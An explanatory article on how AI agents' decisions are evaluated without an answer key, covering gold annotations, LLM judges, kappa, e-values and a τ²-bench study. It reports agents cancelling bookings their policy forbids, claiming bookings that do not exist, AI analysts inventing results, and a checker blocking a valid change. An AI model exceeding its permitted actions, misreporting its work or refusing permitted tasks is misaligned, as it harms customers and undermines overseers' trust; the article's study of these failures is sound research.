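# Ground truth for AI agents' decisions and the case for verified human judgement

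## Agents, decisions and reference answers

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and uses tools that can change things outside the conversation. It may edit a company's code, refund an order or rebook a flight. It has to choose what to attempt, in what order, and when to stop or ask a person. To test or improve those choices, developers need reference answers to compare them with, but many of the choices have no agreed answer.

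In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents serve simulated customers, an airline's agent works under a written policy. If the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, the policy permits a cancellation on any one of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Suppose a customer who bought an economy ticket three weeks ago, without insurance, asks to cancel because their plans have changed. None of the four grounds applies, so the agent should refuse, but the booking software's cancellation tool works whether or not the conditions hold. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) records a test conversation in which an agent in this position cancelled the booking anyway.

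### Decision, execution and trajectory

When the request arrives, the agent can comply, refuse or ask. The best choice depends on the information it has. At the first message, it has neither the booking details nor the customer's reason for cancelling, so it should ask for the reservation number and the reason, as the policy requires. Once it has both and has looked up the fare and the date of purchase, it should refuse, and another question would only waste the customer's time.

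Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the agent could know when it chose. Execution quality is how competently the agent carried out that choice. An agent that wrongly decides to cancel the economy ticket may still execute very well, finding the right reservation, getting a clear yes from the customer, refunding the right card and signing off courteously. An agent serving a business-class passenger may correctly decide to cancel but then give the tool the number of a different trip.

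*Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a paper on scientific agents, assesses a single decision by what the agent chose and whether the available evidence justified the choice. Later events don't count. If the airline had cancelled the flight the next morning, the customer would have been free to cancel anyway and the agent's mistake would have done no harm, but the agent could not have known this. The general reason for excluding later events is that an outcome usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker cannot control (Helzner, 2026, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*). One way to exclude them is to hide them from the grader. In the experiments of *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the grader of a plan saw only the user's goal, the available tools and the plan as first written, so a lucky result could not improve a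 poor plan's grade.

A decision is one step in an agent's trajectory, which is the full record of its steps on one task, including every message, tool call and result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. An agent can write "your flight has been booked" in the last line of its trajectory when the airline's database contains no reservation.

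*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) sorts the choices an agent makes along a trajectory into six kinds: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. An agent should ask when a user says "reschedule the meeting" and two meetings match. It should confirm before it deletes a billing profile, and stop if a file it was going to rename already has the new name. Recovering means repairing or rethinking after a failed step instead of continuing.

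The marks for an agent's individual steps can differ from the mark for its whole trajectory. For example, an agent may fail to get the customer's consent before cancelling a booking that qualifies for cancellation. The final state is correct, but the agent broke the policy. Or it may keep asking questions, each defensible on its own, until the customer gives up. Raters therefore need to know whether to judge each step or the whole trajectory. Existing tests mostly don't measure the second kind of fault. Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited 15 agent benchmarks and found none that scored wasted steps, cost or delay as a main measure.

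### What a choice is marked against

Ground truth is the answer that evaluators score a system against. It can be an answer that is correct no matter who marks it, such as the sum of two numbers, or a label that is treated as correct because someone with the authority to assign it did so. Agent benchmarks mostly use labels.

The usual label is a gold annotation, a prepared record of what should happen in a task. For each task in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of the benchmark with the airline policy above, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for a simulated customer and listed the database changes that a correct agent would make. They then ran an agent on the task, clarified any ambiguous instructions and ran it again, until they were satisfied that the policy allowed only one final state. They ran more than 40 trials of each retail task. To score an agent, a program compares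 the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent earns 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. When a customer requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the gold annotation lists no database changes.

This method works because its designers reworded each customer's instructions until only one ending was acceptable, but real customers do not specify their wishes so completely. Even under these conditions, the answer key can be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect keys and contradictory policies. Anthropic describes a subtler case, in which its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it used a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result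 than the key allowed for. Anthropic considers that the better solution, though an airline might disagree.

Without a gold annotation, evaluators rely on judgement, usually guided by a rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria. One criterion might be that the agent must establish the reason for cancelling before answering. The grader may be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's work. LLM judges are fast and can handle free-form text, but Anthropic advises developers to calibrate them against human graders. The human verdict is then a reference judgement, which stands in for a correct answer that nobody has. Anthropic considers a test task good if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same pass or fail verdict.

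Testing needs a reference because a score is always a comparison. A team that changes its agent can count how many bookings the old and new versions cancelled, but it cannot tell from the counts alone which version chose better. In training, the reference also shapes the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, grades the attempts, and adjusts the model so that highly graded behaviour becomes more likely. If the graders keep approving polite but forbidden cancellations, the next version of the agent will tend to make more of them. Gaps in the reference matter as well as errors. Anthropic recommends testing both the situations that call for a behaviour and those that do not. An airline agent trained only on requests it should refuse, for example, may end up refusing everyone.

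### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

A reference made of judgements is itself a measurement, so it can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when someone repeats the measurement or another rater makes it. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, because some tasks are impossible by design and an agent passes those by leaving the database unchanged. Another run would give the trivial agent much the same score, but that score would not be a valid measure of whether it knew the fare rules.

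LLM judges show the same split. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Two of the judges had a reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs but favoured one position in the pair by more than ten percentage points. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the distinction in two tests. The first checks whether a verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the quality of the work unchanged, and the second whether it changes when a small edit alters that quality. Seven LLM judges scored 0.945 on the first test, where a judge that passed everything would get a perfect score, and 0.319 on the second.

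Human panels are open to the same fault. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that raters who all work from the same distorted record can agree completely and still measure the wrong thing. Agreement is nonetheless worth measuring, since two raters who contradict each other on a yes-or-no question cannot both be right. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people who guessed would also coincide quite often. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

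kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave verdicts at random but used each verdict as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

In an invented example, two pairs of raters review the same 100 decisions by an agent, and the raters in each pair agree with each other on 84. In the first pair, each rater approves half of the decisions. By chance, they would both approve 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both reject 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. In the second pair, each rater approves 90% of the decisions. By chance, they would both approve 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time, so chance agreement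 is 82% and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

| Each rater approves | Both approve | Both reject | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 90 of 100 | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

The counts show where the difference comes from. The raters in the second pair rejected 18 different decisions between them, but both rejected only two of those. They agree on 84% of decisions overall, yet hardly agree about which ones were bad. The second pair's situation is likelier in practice, because most choices by a competent agent will be acceptable and a reviewer is looking for the few that are not.

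Published agreement figures can also fall when they are corrected for chance. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues calculate that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, so the handling of ties may explain part of the drop. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic adjusted for chance.

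Kappa suits two fixed raters who both label every item. Larger or changing panels need a related statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa also tends to fall when one verdict is rare, even if the raters are as careful as before, which is a reason to read it alongside the raw counts. It measures only agreement, so two raters can have a kappa of 1 even if they have learned the same wrong rule.

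### A proposed reference and four questions

In *The evaluator uniqueness primitive*, published on 5 June 2026 under the byline Geoff R., the identity company Ontology proposed a source for the missing answers. The article argues that there are well-understood benchmarks for agents' execution but no standard framework for their decisions. It argues that the ground truth for decisions should be human judgement from evaluators who can each prove they are one unique person without disclosing who they are. Ontology sells the kind of identity tools this scheme would use, so the article shows what the company proposes but doesn't establish whether the proposal works.

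Its complaint about the state of the field is only slightly overstated. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had published their six kinds of decision the month before, but these provide only a vocabulary. The labels treated as correct in their trial came from a single family of AI models, and there was no human-checked subset.

The proposal combines four questions that need separate answers. Suppose an airline collects five ratings of the cancellation case, and all five approve the agent's refusal. The airline would first want to know whether the ratings came from five different people, since one person with five accounts could have submitted them all. Second, it would want to know whether the judges are competent, since five different people may never have read a fare policy. The third question is whether the judgement is correct. Competence makes that more likely but does not guarantee it. Five experienced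 clerks could all misread the purchase date and miss that the customer had booked the previous evening, inside the 24-hour limit. The last question is whether the airline can get enough judgements, because a person needs several minutes to read one conversation carefully and the agent may hold thousands a day.

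## Why a good decision often has no known right answer

When nobody has written an answer key for a decision, its outcome is often a poor substitute. Luck affects the result, and nobody sees what the other options would have led to. Several choices may be defensible, and the user may never have said what matters most to them. The effects may also arrive late or come from many earlier steps combined. Controlled experiments overcome some of these problems, but not all.

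### Luck

Suppose an agent chooses between two investments for a risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average gain. Option A gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1. Option B gains 5 for certain. The expected value of A is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7, so A is the better choice. But A loses 20 one time in ten, and a grader who looks only at the result would then mark the correct decision as wrong. People who review decisions tend to make the same mistake.

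Repeating the choice reduces the problem only slowly. An agent that faces this choice ten times and takes A every time still has a 26% chance of ending with less than the 50 that B would have earned. After a hundred choices, the chance of ending with less than B would have earned falls to about 2%.

Luck can have a large effect on stock trading results. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six language models as trading agents on replayed US market data. When two runs used the same model and differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance element in a run, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 data were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each model would partly reflect luck.

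A rising market makes good decisions even harder to identify, because almost any buyer looks skilled. In Wang's median run, the movement of the whole market and of broad styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant return left to attribute to the agent's own stock-picking. Similarly, every agent tested in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) gained from these general movements, but nine out of ten lost on their choice of individual stocks. Ranking the agents by stock-picking also gave a very different order from ranking them by total return. Even with six months of live trading records from two production systems, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) could not distinguish the leading models by the quality of their decisions.

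Simulating many futures does not automatically remove luck. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), a game-playing program simulated several continuations from the same point and kept the one with the highest score. For the stronger version, most of the improvement came from keeping a lucky continuation of a move it had already chosen.

Whether A is better depends on the user. Suppose the user has savings of 25 and is risk-averse in a common way: each doubling of their money is worth the same to them, so going from 25 to 50 matters as much as going from 50 to 100. Economists model this by using the logarithm of an amount of money as its value. Option A leaves the user with 35 or 5, for an average value of 0.9 × ln 35 + 0.1 × ln 5, or about 3.36. Option B leaves them with 30, which has a value of ln 30, or about 3.40, so this user should choose B. With savings of 100, the same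 user should choose A, which has an average value of about 4.67, compared with 4.65 for B. Neither an agent nor its grader can work out which option is correct without knowing both how much the user has and how they feel about losses.

### The option not taken

A grader who scores a choice by its result also needs to know what the alternatives would have produced. When an airline's agent refuses a cancellation and the customer never flies with the airline again, nobody learns whether an offer to rebook would have kept the customer.

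Trading is unusual because the missing results are public. Anyone can look up the price of a stock the agent did not buy. Wang used this to compare each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where the 50th would indicate no skill. The comparison assumes the agent's orders are too small to change prices much, which is reasonable for a small account trading shares in large companies.

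In software, developers can also test what a different decision would have led to, because they can save a program's state and return to it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* to train agents that fix bugs. Their method picks up to four uncertain decisions in a run, restores the saved state at each one, has the agent do something else and lets it continue to the end. A run scores 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The original action's credit is the original run's score minus the alternative run's score. With equal training time, a model trained this way fixed 41.7% of the bugs in a standard test set, compared with 36.7% for a model trained on final results alone.

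Each of these comparisons is still noisy. After the restored decision, the agent makes more random choices, so the original action can earn credit because the alternative run went wrong later. Replay also works only if the developer can restore the state easily and exactly. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that behaved consistently when rerun.

The choice of alternative also matters, because a grader with hindsight could always pick one that makes the original decision look foolish. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which applies replay to agents that search for information, guards against this by giving the process that proposes the alternative only what the agent had seen by that point. The process never receives the score of either branch.

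Such comparisons are rare. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 papers on agents that build machine-learning models. All 23 judged the agents mainly by the performance of the finished model. None systematically measured the quality of individual decisions, and none explicitly analysed what other decisions would have led to, even though these agents work entirely in software and much of their work could be rerun.

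### Several defensible answers

Even when every alternative is laid out, there may be no single best one. The clearest evidence comes from data analysis, where many analysts can work on the same question independently. In one study, 29 human teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

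AI agents diverge in the same way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. They gave each agent a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. A separate AI auditor then rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still reached conflicting conclusions, in one case about whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more or less closely. Agents told to hunt for confirming results supported the hypothesis more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points, and the shift persisted among runs that passed the audit.

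A single reasonable choice can account for most of a disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents analysed ten years of trading in one investment fund. Whether they measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates of how quickly it had changed. On a question about market efficiency, one technical choice moved the typical estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%, and the research literature supports both options.

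Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of answers. Showing every agent the five top-rated reports reduced the spread sharply, but mainly because the agents copied those reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that the shared answer is right.

Listing all the acceptable answers in advance is hard, even in a field with established methods. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit a fixed list of options.

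Another approach is to accept anything close enough to an expert's answer. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for several fruit-fly behaviour tasks where no ground truth was available. An agent passed if all its outputs fell within a set distance of a scientist's solution. They chose each distance in consultation with scientists, and suggest that measuring how far two scientists differ on the same task would give it a firmer basis. The method suits numerical outputs, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between refusing a customer and offering them a voucher.

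Some choices are still unacceptable. Bertran and colleagues had good grounds for discarding runs with made-up results. Gao and Xiao applied a similar check to ten published studies, and in three of them an AI validator rated the option behind the study's own headline result as invalid. A grader can often rule out bad choices without naming a best one, so a reference for decisions may need to record a set of acceptable answers. Decision theory allows for such a set because, as Helzner notes, it permits any of the options that tie for the highest expected value to the user.

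### Priorities the user did not state

Often the best answer depends on what the user wants, which the agent doesn't know. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to book "a reasonable flight", which leaves out the budget. The user may also care about the departure time or the number of stops. A cheap flight at five in the morning could be excellent for a student but bad for a parent with a baby.

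Pu and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by deleting details from tasks that agents could already do. On one set of tool-using tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 completed every fully specified task within three attempts. Its success rate fell to 60.5% when one detail was missing and to 38.7% when two were. When the agent could ask a simulated user questions, the rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%, respectively.

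Asking is therefore valuable, but it interrupts the user, delays the work and, if it happens too often, reduces their trust. An agent should ask when the value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks, which again depends on the user. The simulated user in these tests always knew the missing detail, whereas a real traveller may not know their budget until they have seen the prices.

An agent can finish a job without noticing that a limit on what it may do was left unstated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20,160 times on 48 tasks, in versions with complete, ambiguous or missing information. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the share of runs that completed the work fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

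The scoring held agents to every constraint, including those they had not seen. That is a sensible way to measure harm to the user, but not the quality of the decision. An agent that opens a private file has not necessarily chosen badly if nothing suggested the file was off limits. If the file's name suggested it held passwords, the agent should have asked first. Someone has to judge which of these cases applies.

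Helzner proposes assessing decisions without an answer key by checking whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. The standard is expected utility, under which an agent should pick the option with the highest average value, given its own beliefs and values. Helzner's measure is zero for an agent that chooses at random and rises without limit as the agent follows the standard more closely. It can detect an agent that responds erratically to odds and stakes, but an agent that consistently books the cheapest flight for travellers who care most about comfort could still score very well. In Helzner's simulations, a realistic number of choices was enough to give a good estimate of how closely an agent followed the standard, but revealed little about its beliefs and values.

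### Late and shared effects

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can see a result. Researchers call working out how much each step helped or hurt the result credit assignment. Suppose a coding agent finds the faulty file at step 5 but ruins the repair at step 40. The tests fail, and a grader who uses only the final result marks down the good step along with the bad one. When a run succeeds, the same grader also rewards any steps that were wasted.

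Developers have several partial remedies. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, proposes blending a score for the whole trajectory with a score for each step. The mix depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its response, on the reasoning that uncertain moments are more likely to be decisive. The method improved training on simulated household and shopping tasks, where a program can check at the end whether the agent succeeded.

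Many real tasks have no such check. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that researchers have tested current methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns. In much longer ones, estimates of how much each turn contributed to the result may become unreliable. The survey describes the problem as largely unsolved where the final reward is uncertain or subjective, or may be delayed indefinitely. For example, an airline that refuses a refund might lose the customer two years later, after its fares, staff and competitors have all changed.

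### What experiments can recover

A controlled trial can test some decisions. If an agent redesigns a booking page, the company can show the old page to some visitors and the new page to others. The company then sees results for both options, and a large enough sample averages out luck. But it still never observes the true effect on all its users, so it has only noisy evidence about whether the agent chose well.

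Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, show how to assess an agent from evidence of this kind. They give each decision a correctness label, written θ, which is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was not. Nobody sees the labels. The agent's quality is a weighted sum of them:

quality = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_Mθ_M

Here M is the number of decisions and each c is a weight. Quality is the number of correct decisions if every weight is 1, and the proportion of correct decisions if every weight is 1/M. An evaluator can also give weight only to the changes the agent decided to keep.

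The evidence about each label takes the form of e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, like the payout on a $1 bet with no expected profit. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1.

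Each decision has two e-values, one that grows when the data count against the decision and one that grows when the data count in its favour. Cho and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a visitor completes a booking. In each trial, one visitor sees the new page and another sees the old one. The change is correct if the new page's true success rate is at least as high as the old page's.

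To calculate the evidence for the change, the evaluator picks two success rates, say 0.6 for the new page and 0.4 for the old. The evaluator then divides the probability of both pages' observed results under those rates by their probability if both pages had a success rate of 0.5, the midpoint. The evidence against the change comes from the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 swapped.

| Result of one paired trial | Calculation | Evidence for the change is multiplied by | Evidence against is multiplied by |
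|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new page succeeds | (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Only the old page succeeds | (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Both succeed | (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both fail | (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The evidence for the change is the product of the multipliers from each trial. If the new page succeeds and the old one fails in ten trials in a row, the evidence reaches 1.44¹⁰, or about 38. A more ordinary run of 30 trials, with 12 wins for the new page, 5 for the old and 13 ties, gives only about 5. If the pages are equally good and each succeeds half the time, each wins a quarter of the trials and the rest are ties. The average multiplier is then (0.25 × 1.44) + (0.25 × 0.64) + (0.5 × 0.96) = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

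This property keeps the method valid when an experiment stops early. The p-value, the usual measure of statistical evidence, is generally valid only if the experimenter fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks it every day and stops as soon as it looks good will too often find effects that do not exist. With e-values, the result stays valid even if the experimenter stops at any time for any reason, just as a gambler cannot make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit. This matters for agents because companies monitor them continuously and shut them down when something looks wrong.

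The method also works when decisions depend on one another, such as when an agent responds to its earlier results. Each multiplier averages at most 1 given everything that happened before it, so the method remains valid whatever the agent's reasons for making the change. To combine evidence across decisions, Cho and colleagues add up winnings instead of multiplying them, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the items depend on one another.

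A false alarm can affect whether an agent's next decision is correct. In an example from Cho and colleagues, an agent ships a good change, but one time in ten the experiment wrongly makes the change look bad, and the agent then ships a "fix" that really is bad. In this example, a procedure that places separate bets for each possible pattern of right and wrong decisions misses the true number of correct decisions 14.5% of the time, although it is designed to miss at most 10% of the time. Cho and colleagues use the same bets for every pattern, which lowers the rate to 4.5%.

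One of the two kinds of bound the method produces is a pair of estimates, an upper and a lower. With no evidence, the upper estimate gives the agent full credit for every decision and the lower estimate gives it none. Evidence against a decision tends to reduce the upper estimate, and evidence for it tends to raise the lower one. The method guarantees that the true quality lies between the averages of the two estimates over many repetitions of the whole process, but in a particular run the upper estimate can be too low or the lower estimate too high.

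The other kind of bound is a confidence set, a range of values for the agent's quality. If the e-values are valid, a 90% set has at most a 10% chance of missing the true value, however the agent behaves.

Cho and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had 50 sessions to speed up NetworkX, an open-source Python package for analysing networks, making one small change per session and building on its earlier changes. The researchers then timed the code before and after every change, on random networks the models had not seen. They stopped timing a change when the evidence on either side reached 100, or after 150 pairs of measurements.

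A change counted as correct if it cut the typical running time by at least a chosen percentage. With the threshold at 5%, an estimated share of at least about 15% of Opus's changes were correct, compared with at most 11% of Haiku's. Opus also stayed ahead at higher thresholds. Even at a threshold of 10%, the 90% confidence sets for both models excluded zero, which is good evidence that each made some substantial improvements.

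The comparison between the models is less certain than the gap between 0.15 and 0.11 makes it look, because both figures are estimates whose guarantees hold only on average. The comparison also covers only one sequence of changes per model, on one package. Cho and colleagues present it as a case study, not a rigorous ranking.

### Choosing the metric and running the trial

These methods test whether a decision improved a chosen metric, but someone still has to choose the metric. In the NetworkX study, a change that saved 6% of the running time but left the code hard to read would count as correct at the 5% threshold. An airline that measured only customer satisfaction would probably find that its agent did better by granting cancellations its policy forbids. An evaluator can add conditions, as in one of Cho and colleagues' examples, which requires a 10% rise in user engagement with no increase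 in crashes. Setting those conditions is also a judgement about what matters, and data on engagement cannot show whether engagement was the right thing to increase.

Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. If the true success rates are 60% for the new booking page and 40% for the old one, the evidence takes roughly 75 paired trials to reach 20. If the rates are 52% and 50%, it takes about 7,500, even with multipliers tuned to those rates. A busy website can collect that many in a day, but a company that signs three large contracts a year cannot. If an effect takes two years to appear, the trial also has to last that long.

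Some decisions cannot be rerun to test the alternative. Wang points out that each day of live trading happens only once, so a model released next year can never trade the days on which today's models were ranked. An agent also cannot return to an earlier state and choose differently after it deletes the only copy of a customer's records, sends a confidential document to the wrong person, or advises a patient to delay an operation. A reviewer can still ask whether the choice was reasonable given what the agent knew, but has to rely on judgement to answer.

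## What automatic scoring catches and misses

A company that cannot run an experiment on its agent's choices can still score them automatically. It can compare the final state of the database with a gold annotation, use an LLM judge to grade the conversation, or apply a fixed rule to the log of the agent's actions. Each method uses different information, so their results can differ for the same conversation.

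### Three verdicts on one cancellation

The agent that cancelled the economy ticket changed a database that should have stayed as it was, so it fails when the final database is compared with the correct one. This comparison detects any wrong change, including a refund to the wrong card. But it doesn't show what steps the agent took, and it requires a known correct result, which an airline doesn't have for the customers who write in today.

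An LLM judge works from the messages and tool calls and needs no answer key. The judge that Im tested passed the conversation in this case, which ended politely with the customer's request granted.

Im's rule is simple. A program compares whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether the agent made one.

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
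| Task calls for a write | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no write | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

The rule marks the forbidden cancellation as a failure and correctly labels it a premature commitment. But it doesn't check what the write contained, so if the task calls for a cancellation and the agent cancels the wrong trip, the label is still "correct action".

The rule also needs someone to record whether each task calls for a write. Im took this from the benchmark's gold annotations and suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request. Doing so is much less work than writing out a full final state, but it would not be enough for cancellations, which should be approved for some customers and refused for others.

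### The τ²-bench comparison

Im used 90 tasks from τ²-bench, 50 for an airline and 40 for an online shop. Two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, producing 2,160 conversations. The conditions differed in which safeguards, if any, checked a write before it went through. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, evaluated each conversation twice, without access to the answer key or the airline's policy.

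The judge's two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but its final verdict matched the gold-state score only 56.2% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that gold-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that gold-state scoring passed. These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of the conversations and that its kappa with gold-state scoring was about 0.07, barely above chance.

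Because the gold-state score could be wrong, two people labelled 120 of the conversations. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each one: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They had the policy and the full conversation, but not the answer key, the name of the model or any automatic score.

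| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.686 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.317 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 74.2% | 0.306 |
| Commitment correctness | 75.0% | 0.477 |

After the first round, the annotators met to align their criteria for policy compliance. They agreed to judge the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would count as compliant. They then relabelled all 120 conversations separately. Raw agreement rose but kappa did not, because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement. They settled the remaining disagreements, 80 of the 360 labels, in another meeting.

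Commitment correctness comes closest to decision quality. In the final labels, 53 of the 120 conversations were wrong on this question. In 11 of those, the agent had made a write that the task did not call for. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its instructions. Im had shortened the longest conversations to fit a limit, so the missing text might have caused the judge's errors. A second test used full conversations and added two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol.

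| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong commitment decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Im's rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Gold-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

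With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct on all three questions. The policy made Sol stricter but worse at telling good decisions from bad. Without it, Sol failed 64% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct conversations, a gap of 44 percentage points. The policy narrowed the gap to 23 points. An airline using that version would have to recheck most of the conversations its agent handled correctly.

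The rule caught all 11 forbidden writes, but the definition of a forbidden write guaranteed this. Im counted one only where the annotators judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a write the task did not call for, and the rule tests for exactly that second condition. Across all 53 wrong decisions, the rule caught 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Even so, no judge in the second test agreed with the human labels on task or commitment correctness significantly better than this crude rule did, and all of them did significantly worse than gold-state scoring.

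On policy compliance, none of the methods beat a program that always answers "compliant", which would match an estimated 68.8% of human labels. The methods may have failed, but the annotators agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of about 0.3), so the labels may also be too unreliable to show that a method works.

The study has other limits. Both agents used models from April 2025, and newer ones may make fewer forbidden writes. All the judges were OpenAI models. Im was one of the two annotators, and both worked for the same company. There were only eleven forbidden writes. Im chose the 120 conversations partly to include cases where the methods disagreed, so the counts in the table can't be read as rates for ordinary traffic.

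The safeguards did little to prevent the bad writes. Without them, the agents made a forbidden write in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations. Adding a language model to check each write against the policy did not reduce these rates by a statistically significant amount. In one shop conversation, the checker kept rejecting a valid change because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The shop's records included the order's status, but it came 950 characters into a result that the software had cut off at 800.

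Rules did worse in the closest earlier study, AgentRewardBench (2025). As Im describes it, experts labelled 1,302 trajectories of web-browsing agents for success, side effects and repetitiveness, and the study compared 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rules with those labels. The rules under-reported the agents' success. On the open web, an agent may find a suitable listing that the rule's writer never considered, whereas an airline's database either contains a cancellation or does not. AgentRewardBench had no policy document and no separate label for the decision to make a change, so it could not show whether judges overlook forbidden changes.

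### Correct endings and skipped checks

Suppose a customer says they booked this morning and asks to cancel under the 24-hour rule, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final state matches the gold annotation and the agent gets full marks, even though the same decision would have wrongly refunded a customer who lied.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such cases. Software first turns the written policy into short programs that check whether each kind of write is allowed. For every write the agent made in a past conversation, the method runs the relevant program and notes which facts the program looks up. It then searches the earlier part of the log for any tool result that gave the agent those facts. The customer's statements don't count. If the agent never obtained the facts but the final state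 is correct, the conversation is a near miss.

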